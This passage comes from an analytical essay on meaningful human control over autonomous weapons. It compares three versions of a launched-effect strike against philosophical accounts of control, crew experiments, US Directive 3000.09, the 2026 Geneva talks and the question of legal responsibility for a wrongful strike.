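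The accounts judge version B differently because they use different criteria. For Amoroso and Tamburrini, the division of work is decisive. Version B falls short of their default because the program selects the target, nobody knew of it beforehand, and civilians may use the road. If the display instead showed several candidates and let the gunner choose, the attack would rise to level 2 and meet their default. Horowitz and Scharre would ask what the gunner knew. A gunner who sees only a cropped picture with a label is close to the person watching the light bulb, while one who has followed the road for ten minutes and knows where friendly troops and villages are is closer to the fighter pilot.

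Another test, suggested by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition, is whether the gunner would have pressed the same button if the software had marked a civilian bus. If so, the gunner's approval does not make the system any more responsive to the presence of civilians, however much information was on the screen.

The disagreement is widest over version C. It sets an area, a category of target and a time limit, all of which Trabucco lists as ways for commanders to exercise control. Horowitz and Scharre also accept weapons that nobody can recall after launch, if operators understand how they will behave. But the crew in version C only suspects that there is armour on the road, which seems too little for Horowitz and Scharre. The same authorisation might satisfy them if reliable intelligence showed that only enemy armour was using a closed military road.

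Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wrote in 2018 that existing robots would not be under meaningful human control if they started attacks without supervision in an unstructured environment, but they left open the possibility that future robots might be. They also pointed out that people can improve tracking by simplifying the surroundings, such as by giving driverless cars their own lanes. The military equivalent would be to use version C only where civilians cannot go.

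Roff and Moyes do not allow an autonomous weapon to move from one attack to another without a new human order. A single launched effect that destroys itself when it strikes can attack only once, so version C might not break that rule, but a swarm with the same authorisation could. The crew would still have trouble meeting two other requirements: the information behind its order must still be relevant when the weapon acts, and there must be some way to intervene in time. Roff and Moyes accept that another system or process could intervene, so an automatic abort when the link fails would help. Without one, the crew would have no way to stop the aircraft after losing the link.

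Winter (2026), in *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them*, combines several of these demands. He would require a solid chain of command, operators who can anticipate a weapon's effects, fixed mission parameters, a defined area and a way to deactivate the weapon. Version C has the fixed parameters and the area, but losing the link removes the means of deactivation unless the aircraft can shut itself down. Winter considers it safest to keep such weapons under an operator's direct control at all times.

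### What the crew experiments imply

Boardman and McNeish report six dimensions of human control that a NATO research team developed: freedom of choice, the ability to influence the system, time to do so, understanding of the situation, understanding of the system, and the ability to predict what the system will do. A person can have more or less of each, so the list is useful for interpreting the experiments, which measured several of these dimensions.

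**Understanding of the situation** can disappear while the crew is formally supervising. In the Munich simulator, three-quarters of the fighter pilots could not state the number and type of missile systems they had encountered while uncrewed jets chose the targets, even though the link worked and the pilots were not overwhelmed. A working link in version C therefore means that the crew could have stopped the aircraft, but not that the crew would have known when to do so. Crews' own reports are an unreliable check, because observers in the 2007 Apache study rated the gunners' workload much higher than the gunners did.

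Operators' understanding also depends on what their screens show. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado made a conscious decision, which is part of Horowitz and Scharre's first component, but a wrong icon left it without the information that the second requires.

**Time** must be sufficient for every decision, including those that arrive together. In the example of 200 vehicles with 5 targets, the software marked about 14 vehicles. If a proper check takes 20 seconds, the gunner needs almost five minutes to check them all. Spending 5 seconds on each vehicle takes just over a minute in total but skips three-quarters of each check, so a plan that allows only the shorter time cannot assume proper checks.

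An article in the German journal Ethik und Militär (2024) finds the same conflict in a demonstrator for the Future Combat Air System, a European project to link crewed jets with uncrewed aircraft. The demonstrator's screen closely resembles version B. It shows an aerial view in which software has labelled a vehicle as a Russian air defence system, with a probability of 83 percent. An enlarged picture marks the parts the software has recognised as a cannon and a radar, and buttons let the operator investigate further. Operators have to trust the software unless they use these buttons for most objects, which would lose most of the speed it was supposed to provide.

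The article also questions whether operators could have real control even with unlimited time, because nobody can fully explain how the software reaches its labels. This goes too far, since a gunner can look at the picture and see whether the vehicle has a radar dish without knowing how a neural network found it. The doubt is more serious when the picture is too poor for a human to judge, because the gunner then has nothing to check the label against.

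**Understanding of the system** must include how it performs where the crew will use it. The vehicle detector described earlier lost more than half its score on an unfamiliar collection of images. A single test before the weapon enters service therefore cannot satisfy Horowitz and Scharre's third component. The West Point experiment also suggests how Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's gap between programmers and commanders could arise. Cadets deferred more to an adviser reputed to have been thoroughly tested, although it was no more accurate. A commander who hears only that a weapon has "passed testing" may understand its limits less well than before.

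**Freedom to refuse is the dimension that approval buttons appear to guarantee**, but the reliance experiments show that people use it very unevenly. They usually gave way to a robot that disagreed at random, while labels had no significant effect on the Australian trainees, who could see the video for themselves. An approval in version B is therefore weak evidence of control by itself.

Commanders could measure tracking by planting false marks in simulator missions. If a gunner rejects 80 percent of the marks on buses but only 10 percent of those on tanks, the decision responds to what is on the road, which it does not if the gunner approves both equally often. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that someone must decide how much responsiveness is enough. None of the experiments can settle this, because it depends on how many wrongful deaths people are prepared to risk.

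Evidence from helicopter pilots modestly supports Amoroso and Tamburrini's preference for level 2 over level 3. Pilots who chose among several plans handled requests almost as fast as those who received one proposal, and kept better track of where their aircraft were. However, the results were statistically weak and concerned flight plans, not targets. A choice among targets may also be falsely reassuring. If all the candidates are civilian vehicles, the gunner needs to be able to reject the whole list.

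### The vagueness objection

Horowitz and Scharre warned that without a clear definition, "meaningful human control" could become an "empty platitude" that seemed to solve a problem but only moved the argument to the word "meaningful". They left open whether people must exercise control over each attack, over the rules for a whole operation, or in the design of the weapon. Veluwenkamp (2022) wrote *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* partly to resolve an ambiguity in the philosophical work on the concept.

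Roff and Moyes reply that "meaningful" was always meant to mark a question diplomats still had to settle, which is what kind of control is necessary. Diplomats can start on that question without first agreeing on what makes a weapon autonomous. According to Roff's later essay, Moyes privately called the term a "political concept" for bringing states to the negotiating table. Some delegations still want the phrase in an international text, while the United States opposes such fixed formulas, as the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* reports. Davidovic (2025) argues in *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare* that workable policy needs a careful classification of the different ways humans can control AI.

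The reply justifies starting negotiations with a vague phrase, but it is a poor reason to leave the phrase undefined in a rule. The accounts agree that a gunner who approves marks by reflex lacks meaningful control, but they disagree about version C, where an army deciding what to buy most needs an answer. Two governments could both promise meaningful human control, and one could still send out weapons to hunt for 20 minutes without a link.

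The phrase "meaningful human control" becomes much clearer when a rule specifies a required step and a numerical limit. "A person must identify each target on live video no more than 30 seconds before the strike" leaves little to interpret. But that rule would be wrong for some weapons, which is why Amoroso and Tamburrini want different rules for different settings.

### The comparison with missiles

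In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of scholars, proposed standards that required "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and a means of rapidly suspending the attack. Horowitz and Scharre argued against these standards on the grounds that nobody can call back an artillery shell, and that a pilot may fire a missile at an aircraft the pilot sees only as a symbol. Even slings and catapults would have failed both requirements. It can therefore seem unfair to demand that the crew of a launched effect see the target and be able to stop the attack. Roff adds in her CERL essay that preferring an unguided mortar to a more accurate weapon only because a human had fired it would be inhumane.

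The comparison is a good argument against requiring that people be able to stop every attack, but a weaker one against requiring that a person choose the target. A shell that misses usually lands near where the gunner aimed, but a launched effect that mistakes a bus for an armoured carrier can cross the whole search area to reach it. Shells and rockets also reach the ground soon after firing, so the situation has less time to change than it does during a 20-minute search.

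Armed forces have sometimes demanded the same of missiles. An earlier version of Brimstone worked only in its autonomous mode, which was incompatible with the rules of engagement for Afghanistan. According to Amoroso and Tamburrini, in 2007 the Royal Air Force urgently requested a change that would let a person select the target with a laser. The missile's users had decided it needed more human control once it could choose between objects on the ground, where civilians might be.

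### The cost of slow decisions

Trabucco objects in her Modern War Institute article that requiring a person to authorise each attack gives up the main advantage of autonomy, since human decisions are slower and can be mistaken. The delay can be fatal in combat, because a missile launcher that has just detected the helicopter may fire while the gunner is still studying an image of the launcher. People can also misread correct data from a machine, as the crew of the USS Vincennes did with the ship's combat system when they shot down an airliner.

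One answer is to make exceptions where lives depend on a response within seconds. Horowitz and Scharre counted at least 30 countries with defensive systems that can shoot at incoming missiles, rockets or aircraft under human supervision, and these had operated for decades without much controversy. Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow such systems at level 4. Incoming rockets carry no people, and the systems can fire only when something approaches. A launched effect that searches a road for vehicles is quite different, even if its crew would feel safer with fast approval.

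A second answer is that saving time or reducing errors would not settle the matter. Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, argue against autonomous weapons even if the weapons follow the rules on the conduct of hostilities better than people do. Amoroso and Tamburrini argue from human dignity that a person whom a machine selects for death cannot appeal to the shared humanity of whoever is on the other side. For those who accept this, using a machine with a better record would still be wrong. That position is hard to justify to civilians who would have survived if the more accurate machine had been used, and people who judge weapons mainly by the number of deaths will reject it.

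The value of speed also depends on how often the software is right. In the earlier example of 5 targets among 200 vehicles, striking every marked vehicle without a check would hit about two non-targets for every target. The case for speed is much stronger against an armoured column, though some of the wrongly marked vehicles may still have families inside.

Crews can also save time by preparing, without giving up the decision. A gunner who has studied the road, knows which civilian vehicles the software tends to mark and has agreed with the commander on what would rule out an attack can make a better judgement in ten seconds than an unprepared gunner can in thirty. Preparation helps with foreseeable cases, but the crew will still need more time for a truck unlike any in the briefing.

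## Rules on human judgement in the use of force

An Apache gunner must obey the law of armed conflict and US weapons policy, but need not satisfy any philosophical account of control. The law covers every weapon, from rifles to launched effects. The Pentagon also has a directive on weapons that select or home in on targets. Governments have argued in Geneva for more than ten years about whether such weapons need their own international rules.

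### The law of armed conflict

People who plan or carry out an attack have three main duties:

- **Distinction.** They may direct attacks only at fighters and military objects, never at civilians or civilian objects.
- **Proportionality.** They may not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.
- **Precautions in attack.** They must do everything feasible to check that the target is military, choose weapons and methods that limit harm to civilians, and call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian or the harm would be excessive.

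The fullest treaty version of these duties is in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, from 1977. The United States has not ratified it but accepts the three duties in some form.

Software can help with distinction, for example by helping to tell a tank from a bus. Proportionality is harder to delegate. If a tank is standing beside a farmhouse with a family inside, software might estimate how many of them a strike would kill, but the military advantage depends on the commander's plan. Destroying the tank matters far more if it is about to cut off a retreating battalion than if it has broken down. Someone then has to decide whether the advantage justifies the risk to the family, because sensors cannot measure that.

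The Protocol places the duty to verify a target on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The law's obligations fall on states and individuals, not on machines, as bdnews24 (2026) notes in a report on the Geneva talks. But no article of the Protocol requires a person to approve each target separately. It is therefore debatable whether the crew in version C, which authorises attacks on one type of vehicle for 20 minutes, has done everything feasible to verify what the aircraft will hit. It might have done so on a closed military road, but that is hard to argue for a road that buses use. Once the link fails, the crew also cannot call off an unlawful attack, as the law requires it to do.

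### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The US Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09 in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The revised directive, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires the armed forces to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Its glossary does not define "appropriate".

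This requirement concerns design, so a weapon can meet it even if a hurried gunner uses no judgement in a particular attack. The judgement can also come from a commander, long before the strike. According to the July 2026 Just Security analysis *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, US diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately flexible because the right level of judgement depends on where and how forces use the weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for leaving the phrase as ambiguous as it had been in 2012. The criticism is fair for version B, because nobody could work out from the text how many seconds the gunner needs.

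Other requirements are more specific. A weapon must finish its attack within the time and area that the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from the operator. Its display must make clear which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will. Brand and Schulte's cockpit assistant might not have met this requirement, because pilots were sometimes unsure what it was doing for them. The services must also watch for changes in the weapon's surroundings that call for new tests, which should apply when software trained on summer pictures is used for combat in snow.

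### Where the directive draws the line

The directive classifies a weapon as semi-autonomous if an operator selects the individual targets or "specific target groups", and as autonomous if the weapon itself selects targets once activated.

A semi-autonomous weapon can be highly automated. Software may find, track and identify possible targets, cue them to the operator, prioritise the targets that the operator has selected, time the shot and guide the weapon to its target. The directive does not mention ranking possible targets before the operator has selected any, but its list of permitted functions is open-ended. Software could therefore mark 14 vehicles, rank a missile launcher first and recommend striking it, and the weapon would still be semi-autonomous if the operator decided whether to strike.

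A specific target group is a discrete set of objects, such as one particular formation of enemy tanks. A general class of objects does not count, nor does a model of tank.

| Version | Likely category | Senior review | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: the gunner picks a vehicle on video | Semi-autonomous | No | Whether the aircraft also has an autonomous mode |
| B: software marks a vehicle and the gunner approves in seconds | Semi-autonomous | No | Whether approving a mark counts as selecting |
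| C: the crew authorises attacks on a type of vehicle for 20 minutes | Autonomous | Yes | Whether the crew still supervises a weapon whose link may fail |

The doubt about version B arises because the directive defines target selection as identifying a target "for engagement". The software identified and proposed the vehicle, so someone could argue that the software selected it. The Pentagon would probably disagree, because the gunner can refuse and so keeps control over the decision. But the directive sets no minimum time or evidence for that decision, so the weapon stays in the same category whether the gunner studies the video or taps "approve" by reflex.

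Version C is easier to classify. It is autonomous, even though people chose the area and the time limit, because a type of vehicle is not a specific target group. By the same reasoning, Just Security suggests that the Israeli Harpy, a drone from the early 1990s that searches for enemy radars and dives into them, was arguably autonomous. An operator-supervised weapon must let people intervene "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", which is hard to guarantee over a link that the enemy can jam. Version C would need a review whether or not it counts as operator-supervised, because the directive's exemption for supervised weapons covers those that use lethal force only in defence.

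#### Harder cases

Just Security describes a brigade that launches a swarm at a tank formation scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. When the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to hide. The commander selected that formation, but it is unclear whether the swarm may now hunt for its tanks one by one. At 30 kilometres per hour, a tank could have travelled up to 10 kilometres in any direction, which gives a search area of about 314 square kilometres. A swarm that searched the whole area would have trouble telling the original tanks from any others, and in practice would be attacking a class of target.

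The definitions also use different tests. A weapon is autonomous if it *can* select targets, and semi-autonomous if its makers or users *intend* it to engage only targets an operator has selected, so a single weapon could meet both definitions. Just Security gives the example of Altius, which Anduril has marketed with an operator "on the loop", but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final decision to attack. By that account, the aircraft is semi-autonomous because of how people choose to use it, whatever its software could do.

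The directive does not cover unarmed aircraft. In the Capstone 6 strike, only one of the three launched effects was a weapon. The other two were scouts, but their recognition software may have influenced what the weapon hit more than the weapon itself did. The Pentagon could treat all three as one weapon system, but the directive does not settle whether they count as one.

### Senior review and its exemptions

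The directive allows autonomous weapons but requires three senior officials to approve each one before formal development and three to approve it again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering at the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment at the second.

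At the first review, the officials check that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. Before the weapon is fielded, they check that tests have shown that the displays and training let people exercise appropriate judgement, and that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it behaves in unintended ways. Lawyers review the weapon at both stages. If its software, mission, surroundings or targets later change substantially, it needs a new review.

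Four kinds of weapon are exempt:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are meant to act as autonomous ones
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided that the targets are equipment
- supervised autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles, again only against equipment
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment.

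The second exemption would probably cover a launched effect that intercepts a missile heading for an Apache, but probably not one that attacks the launcher, because the exemption covers intercepting attacks and a launcher may have people in it.

A weapon with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes needs the review. This applies to the armed LRPM if its optional on-the-loop mode lets it select targets. Senior officials would then have to approve the weapon, even if crews rarely use that mode. Commanders in the field also need that approval to turn an exempt weapon into a version C weapon.

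The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of "urgent military need". The general requirement for human judgement and everyone's duties under the law of armed conflict still apply, but the waiver removes the main occasion on which someone outside the programme would check that they are met.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

The Pentagon last revised the directive in 2023, according to NOTUS's June 2026 news report *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and annual reviews after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the update, so the 2023 wording may no longer be current.

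The memorandum only hints at what the new text should contain, and it does not use the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". The update is supposed to ensure that AI systems respect the chain of command. Elsewhere, the memorandum requires "controllability", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A human on the loop could meet that definition without approving any target.

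The 2023 text of the directive does not contain the phrase "in the loop", and the review exists for weapons that attack without further human input. A Pentagon official told NOTUS that, under the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop" when forces use autonomous capabilities. That may describe practice, but it does not describe the text.

The Pentagon has also tried to limit the restrictions suppliers can impose. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it to require AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The AI company Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon responded in February and March with coercive measures that Arms Control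 Today calls unprecedented. If vendors have to accept any lawful use, only the law and the government's own policy will limit how their models are used.

Congress could make some of that policy harder to change. The Senate's draft of the annual defence bill would forbid the armed forces to use AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", and would require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS that a law securing the human role in decisions to use force could make a difference. But the draft does not define that judgement, so the phrase would remain vague even if it became law.

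### The wording agreed in Geneva

The international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to draft elements of an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, without deciding whether it would be binding. The group met for 30 days over three years under a Dutch diplomat, Robert in den Bosch.

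For much of that time, the drafts used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, a newsletter from a disarmament group, records that In den Bosch asked delegates whether this allowed for indirect control, which people exercise before the system selects a target. Version C raises the same question. In September 2025, delegates were still debating what the phrase meant, according to Varella (2025) in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. The phrase was still in the group's December draft, the *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025). Under the same draft, states would refrain from making, acquiring or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully.

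The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. A few days later, In den Bosch summarised it at a meeting to prepare the United Nations' Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties. The agreed elements require control and human judgement to ensure that attacks comply with the law of armed conflict, and specify how people are to exercise them. They also require that people be able to understand how a weapon will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances.

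Before the adoption, In den Bosch explained how he understood the definition in a session that the United Nations transcribed. In his reading, a system's capabilities determine whether the text covers it, regardless of its intended purpose. A "specific group of targets" is one that the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. If people name only a class of targets and the system chooses among them, the text covers the system.

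Version C therefore counts as autonomous under the Geneva text as well as the Washington one. The two texts could still classify a weapon like the Altius differently, because an army's decision to use it only against selected targets would not change what it can do.

States that agreed on the wording still disagreed about its effect. Turkey joined the consensus on the understanding that "control and human judgment" created no new legal standard and did not require constant direct control in every phase. It also recorded that one paragraph did not rule out autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within limits a person had authorised beforehand. On a generous reading, that could describe version C. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced important deletions at the last minute.

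### National positions

**Russia** told the September meeting that existing law fully applies to weapons with AI and that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. It called human control important for complying with the law, but wanted each state to decide what form that control takes. Russia would therefore decide for itself whether 20 minutes without a link was acceptable. Just Security reports that since February 2025 Russia has used the V2U, a loitering munition that can reportedly select and attack targets without an operator.

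**China** supported developing rules under the convention and a new mandate that everyone could accept. It had been more specific in a 2022 working paper, which described "unacceptable" autonomous weapons as lethal, free of human control throughout their task, impossible to stop, indiscriminate in their effects and able to evolve through learning. If a weapon must have all five features, the category is very narrow. Version C would fall outside it, because the crew sets limits beforehand and can stop the aircraft while the link works.

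**The United Kingdom** welcomed the experts' report and called for a new mandate to build on it, but did not say whether the result should be binding. The Ministry of Defence's rules on AI, from November 2024, require "appropriate human oversight", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. In its broader policy, *Ambitious, safe, responsible*, the ministry promises meaningful human control "through context-appropriate human involvement". "Meaningful human control" is the campaigners' phrase, but the qualification lets the amount of involvement vary, so limits set before launch might be enough for some weapons.

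**Germany** and six other European states proposed a two-part approach in a 2022 working paper. States would rule out autonomous weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and would regulate other autonomous weapons through measures that include appropriate human control. The first part would exclude little. For example, it would not cover the demonstrator for the Future Combat Air System, in which Germany is a partner, because an operator decides what to do about each labelled vehicle, even if the operator hardly looks at it. Only the second part could require the operator to check each vehicle properly.

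**The International Committee of the Red Cross**, which promotes the law of armed conflict, has the most demanding position of the five. In 2021 it recommended binding rules that would prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict. Other autonomous weapons could attack only objects that are military by nature, within limits on time, area and scale, and only where no civilians are present. People would have to be able to supervise these weapons and intervene. Version C would break the rule on civilians on a road that buses use. Even on an empty road, failing links would be a problem because they could prevent people from supervising and intervening.

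All five accept some human role, so agreement on the phrase "human control" reveals little. They disagree about whether anyone other than the state using the weapon should decide how much human control is enough.

### The decision of 21 November 2026

Support for negotiations had grown before the review conference opened in November. In September 2025, 42 states called for meaningful human control in a joint statement, according to The Cove. By August 2026, more than 70 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' text, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots (2026). Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the conference start those negotiations.

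The UN talks ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports. The parties left open whether it would be legally binding. According to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026), around 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel were opposed. Russian objections to the rules of procedure had also forced some formal meetings to be cancelled.

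The Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, called the result a significant achievement, and a diplomat from a country in favour of new law told Reuters that it was "disappointing but could have been much worse". The diplomat's description seems about right, because the experts' task has moved from formulating elements to developing rules by a target date, but every party still has a veto in the talks. Neither news report mentions new wording on human control, so the September text is the best guide to what the parties might agree.

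### A binding treaty or national review

Austria argued in September that without a treaty, "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine existing law. The positions above support this, since armies that all promise human control could apply very different rules to the same aircraft. Russia and the United States reply that existing law is enough. They are right about the worst cases, because a crew that sends a weapon down a busy road without taking feasible precautions is already breaking the law. But a treaty could specify how recently someone must have looked at the road, which existing law does not.

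A treaty might not bind the countries whose weapons matter most. Russia and the United States can block an agreement in Geneva, so some observers and former officers want states to consider negotiating elsewhere. Governments did this for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. Supporters say such bans also put pressure on countries that do not join. That pressure has limits, and members can leave, as Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to do with the mine treaty in 2025.

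Compliance would also be hard to check, because the aircraft in versions B and C could be identical except for a software setting, and an inspector couldn't tell them apart by counting airframes. However, much of the law of armed conflict has the same weakness. Outsiders usually can't verify in advance that an army will spare civilians, but few people consider that a reason to drop the duty to spare them.

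National review can be more detailed than rules diplomats write for 128 countries, because officials with access to secret test results can judge one weapon against one kind of target in one setting. These officials can also revise their rules quickly. Senator Mike Rounds told NOTUS that a policy on this technology could be outdated within six months.

A president can loosen the rules just as quickly, by ordering a rewrite in 90 days. The American reviewers also work for the department that wants the weapon, and the deputy head of that department can waive the review. Human Rights Watch objects that the directive makes it easier for the Pentagon to keep developing autonomous weapons, as long as it follows existing law and its own procedures. There is another gap in Version B, where a weapon whose operator approves every mark by reflex may never go before the senior reviewers.

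Governments could combine the two. A treaty could adopt the rule that the directive and In den Bosch's reading of the Geneva text already share, that naming a class of targets does not count as selecting a target. It could leave the testing of individual weapons to national reviewers. Under the US directive, though, a weapon that crosses this line goes to a review, which it can pass. Austria wants a protocol that separates "the acceptable and the unacceptable". If the line served that purpose, version C would be illegal however well the aircraft did in its tests.

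## Who answers for a wrongful strike

Suppose the software in version B marks a farm truck loaded with irrigation pipes as a rocket launcher. The gunner sees a cropped picture with that label, has five seconds to decide, and approves. The launched effect hits the truck and kills the four people in it. The gunner made the last decision, but several other people could have prevented the strike, and some of them had more time and better information.

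### When a mistake is a crime

A strike can break the law of armed conflict without being a war crime, as Rona (2026) explains in *The Iranian School Strike*. Whether it is a war crime often depends on the attacker's state of mind. A gunner who recognises the truck as civilian and approves the strike anyway acts with **intent**. One who sees a serious risk that it is civilian and unreasonably goes ahead is **reckless**. One who overlooks a risk that a careful gunner would have noticed is **negligent**.

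Boothby (2026), a former Royal Air Force lawyer, writes in *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack* that attackers commit the war crime of attacking civilians only if they direct the attack at civilians intentionally and with the required knowledge. Lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted it for unlawful attacks on civilians. The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, normally requires intent and knowledge, and most lawyers think this excludes recklessness. Kumar (2026) argues in *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?* that a reckless attack may still be criminal.

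Whether a gunner was reckless could depend on what trainers had said about the software. In the earlier example of 5 targets among 200 vehicles, only about a third of the marks were right. A gunner who knew that figure and approved a mark without looking would be reckless, because they would be knowingly taking a serious risk. Someone who had heard only that the software "finds 90 percent of targets" might honestly believe that nearly every mark was a target, in which case the same approval would not be reckless.

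### Responsibility in version B

The gunner knew little beyond the picture and the label, but could have refused or, if the display allowed it, switched to live video. If they honestly believed the label, a prosecution for war crimes would almost certainly fail. US military law also punishes neglect of duty, which is easier to prove. *When Intelligence Fails* (Orenstein, 2026), a legal analysis quoted in Lawyers, Guns & Money's *Minab Revisited* (2026), points to Article 92 of the military's criminal code, under which prosecutors have to prove that someone culpably neglected a duty, but not that they meant to hit a civilian target. A gunner who skipped a required check could face such a charge, but one who spent all five seconds studying the picture would be hard to accuse of neglect.

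The air mission commander answers for the orders given to the flight, and could have told crews not to approve a strike from a cropped picture alone. The commander may have known more about the road, for instance that farmers used it at that hour, but may never have seen the gunner's screen.

The commander who set the rules had the most influence and was under the least time pressure. That commander decided to use the software on this road and allowed five seconds for each approval. Under the doctrine of *command responsibility*, commanders are criminally liable if they knew or should have known about their subordinates' crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent, report or punish them. Miller (2021), a US Army lawyer, adds in *Command Responsibility* that commanders must seek out information that is reasonably available and cannot defend themselves by citing assurances they should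 have known were unreliable.

Command responsibility doesn't fit the farm truck case well, though, because it makes commanders liable for other people's crimes. A gunner who made an honest mistake has committed no crime, and software cannot commit one. A prosecutor would have to show that the commander's own decision was criminal. If a test report warned that gunners need 20 seconds and the commander allowed 5, that would be evidence of recklessness, and the evidence would be stronger after a second or third wrongful strike under the same rule.

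Testers knew how the software performed on the vehicles they had tried. They could have included farm vehicles, or warned that they had left them out. An incomplete test is usually a professional failing, while leaving a known fault out of the report could be neglect of duty or worse. The weapon review might have caught the gap, although a version B weapon may never go before the senior reviewers.

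The developers chose the training images and decided that the gunner would see a cropped picture. Months before the strike, they could have changed both, but they did not know where the Army would use the software. The relatives of the dead would have trouble suing the company. Law professor Crootof (2026) writes in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* that US military contractors are protected from product liability, so taxpayers, soldiers and foreign civilians bear the consequences of defects.

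A state is responsible for the conduct of its armed forces whether or not any individual is found guilty. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* argues that the duty to verify a target covers the whole targeting process, including the stages where software classifies objects. A short time limit, a cropped picture and a test without farm vehicles could therefore together constitute a failure to take feasible precautions, even if no one person's part in it was a crime. The state would then owe reparation, which can include compensation and an apology.

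But the state does not owe reparation for every mistake, because, as Crootof notes, it is responsible only for internationally wrongful acts. If the crew and its commanders had done everything feasible and still hit the truck, the strike might have been lawful, and any payment would then be voluntary. Crootof adds that even when a state has broken the law, the injured civilians or their families are not guaranteed money.

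The US has seldom punished anyone for such deaths. In 2015 a US strike on a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killed at least 42 people. The military disciplined 16 service members but prosecuted none. *Mistakes in War* (2024) recounts a 2021 US drone strike in Kabul that killed ten civilians, including an aid worker and seven children from his family. The Pentagon called it a "tragic mistake", offered payments to the relatives and disciplined nobody.

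### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers think that autonomous weapons create a deeper problem than weak enforcement. Matthias (2004), in *The Responsibility Gap*, argued that when machines learn and change their own rules as they operate, nobody has enough control over them to be fairly responsible for what they do. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied a similar argument to weapons. It runs roughly as follows:

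1. An army may fight only in ways that leave someone who can justly answer for wrongful deaths.
2. People can justly answer only for what they could foresee and control.
3. Neither the programmers nor the commander can foresee or control which targets a truly autonomous weapon will choose.
4. The weapon cannot answer for its choices, because nobody can meaningfully punish a machine.
5. So nobody can justly answer for the deaths it wrongly causes, and armies should not use it.

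Sparrow bases the first premise on respect for the people killed. He holds that their lives matter enough that somebody should accept responsibility for ending them. The premise is attractive but demanding. It would seem to rule out artillery, since shells sometimes fail in ways nobody could have prevented, and few people accept that conclusion.

The third premise is the easiest to attack. Developers can freeze recognition software before a mission so that it doesn't learn in flight, in which case it isn't the kind of machine Matthias described. A commander can also know that the software will misidentify some vehicles without knowing which ones.

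In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, Filler gives the usual military answer, that commanders are responsible for what they choose to deploy. They must not use a system they cannot reliably understand in the setting where they plan to use it. Filler compares trusting an algorithm without questioning it to ordering fire on the basis of an unverified report. He also cites a ship's captain who loses her command after a negligent collision that happened while she was asleep.

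The captain's case shows the strength and the limit of this reply. The navy can remove her because she was in charge, but a criminal court would want proof of what she knew or did. Sparrow would object that it is unfair to hold commanders responsible for choices they could not control, but they do control the decision to take the risk, so it is fair to judge them on how large the risk was and how much they knew about it. When a careful commander takes a small, reasonable risk and people die, perhaps nobody deserves punishment. Crootof has long argued for a way to compensate civilians harmed by accidents in war, which would give the families some redress even when nobody is to blame.

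### The same test in version C

Suppose the link in version C fails in the sixth minute of the 20-minute authorisation, and the launched effect later strikes the farm truck.

| Person | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|
| Gunner | Approved this truck after seeing a picture | Helped to authorise the search but never saw the truck |
| Air mission commander | Could have ordered a slower check | Could have refused to release the aircraft over a road that civilians use |
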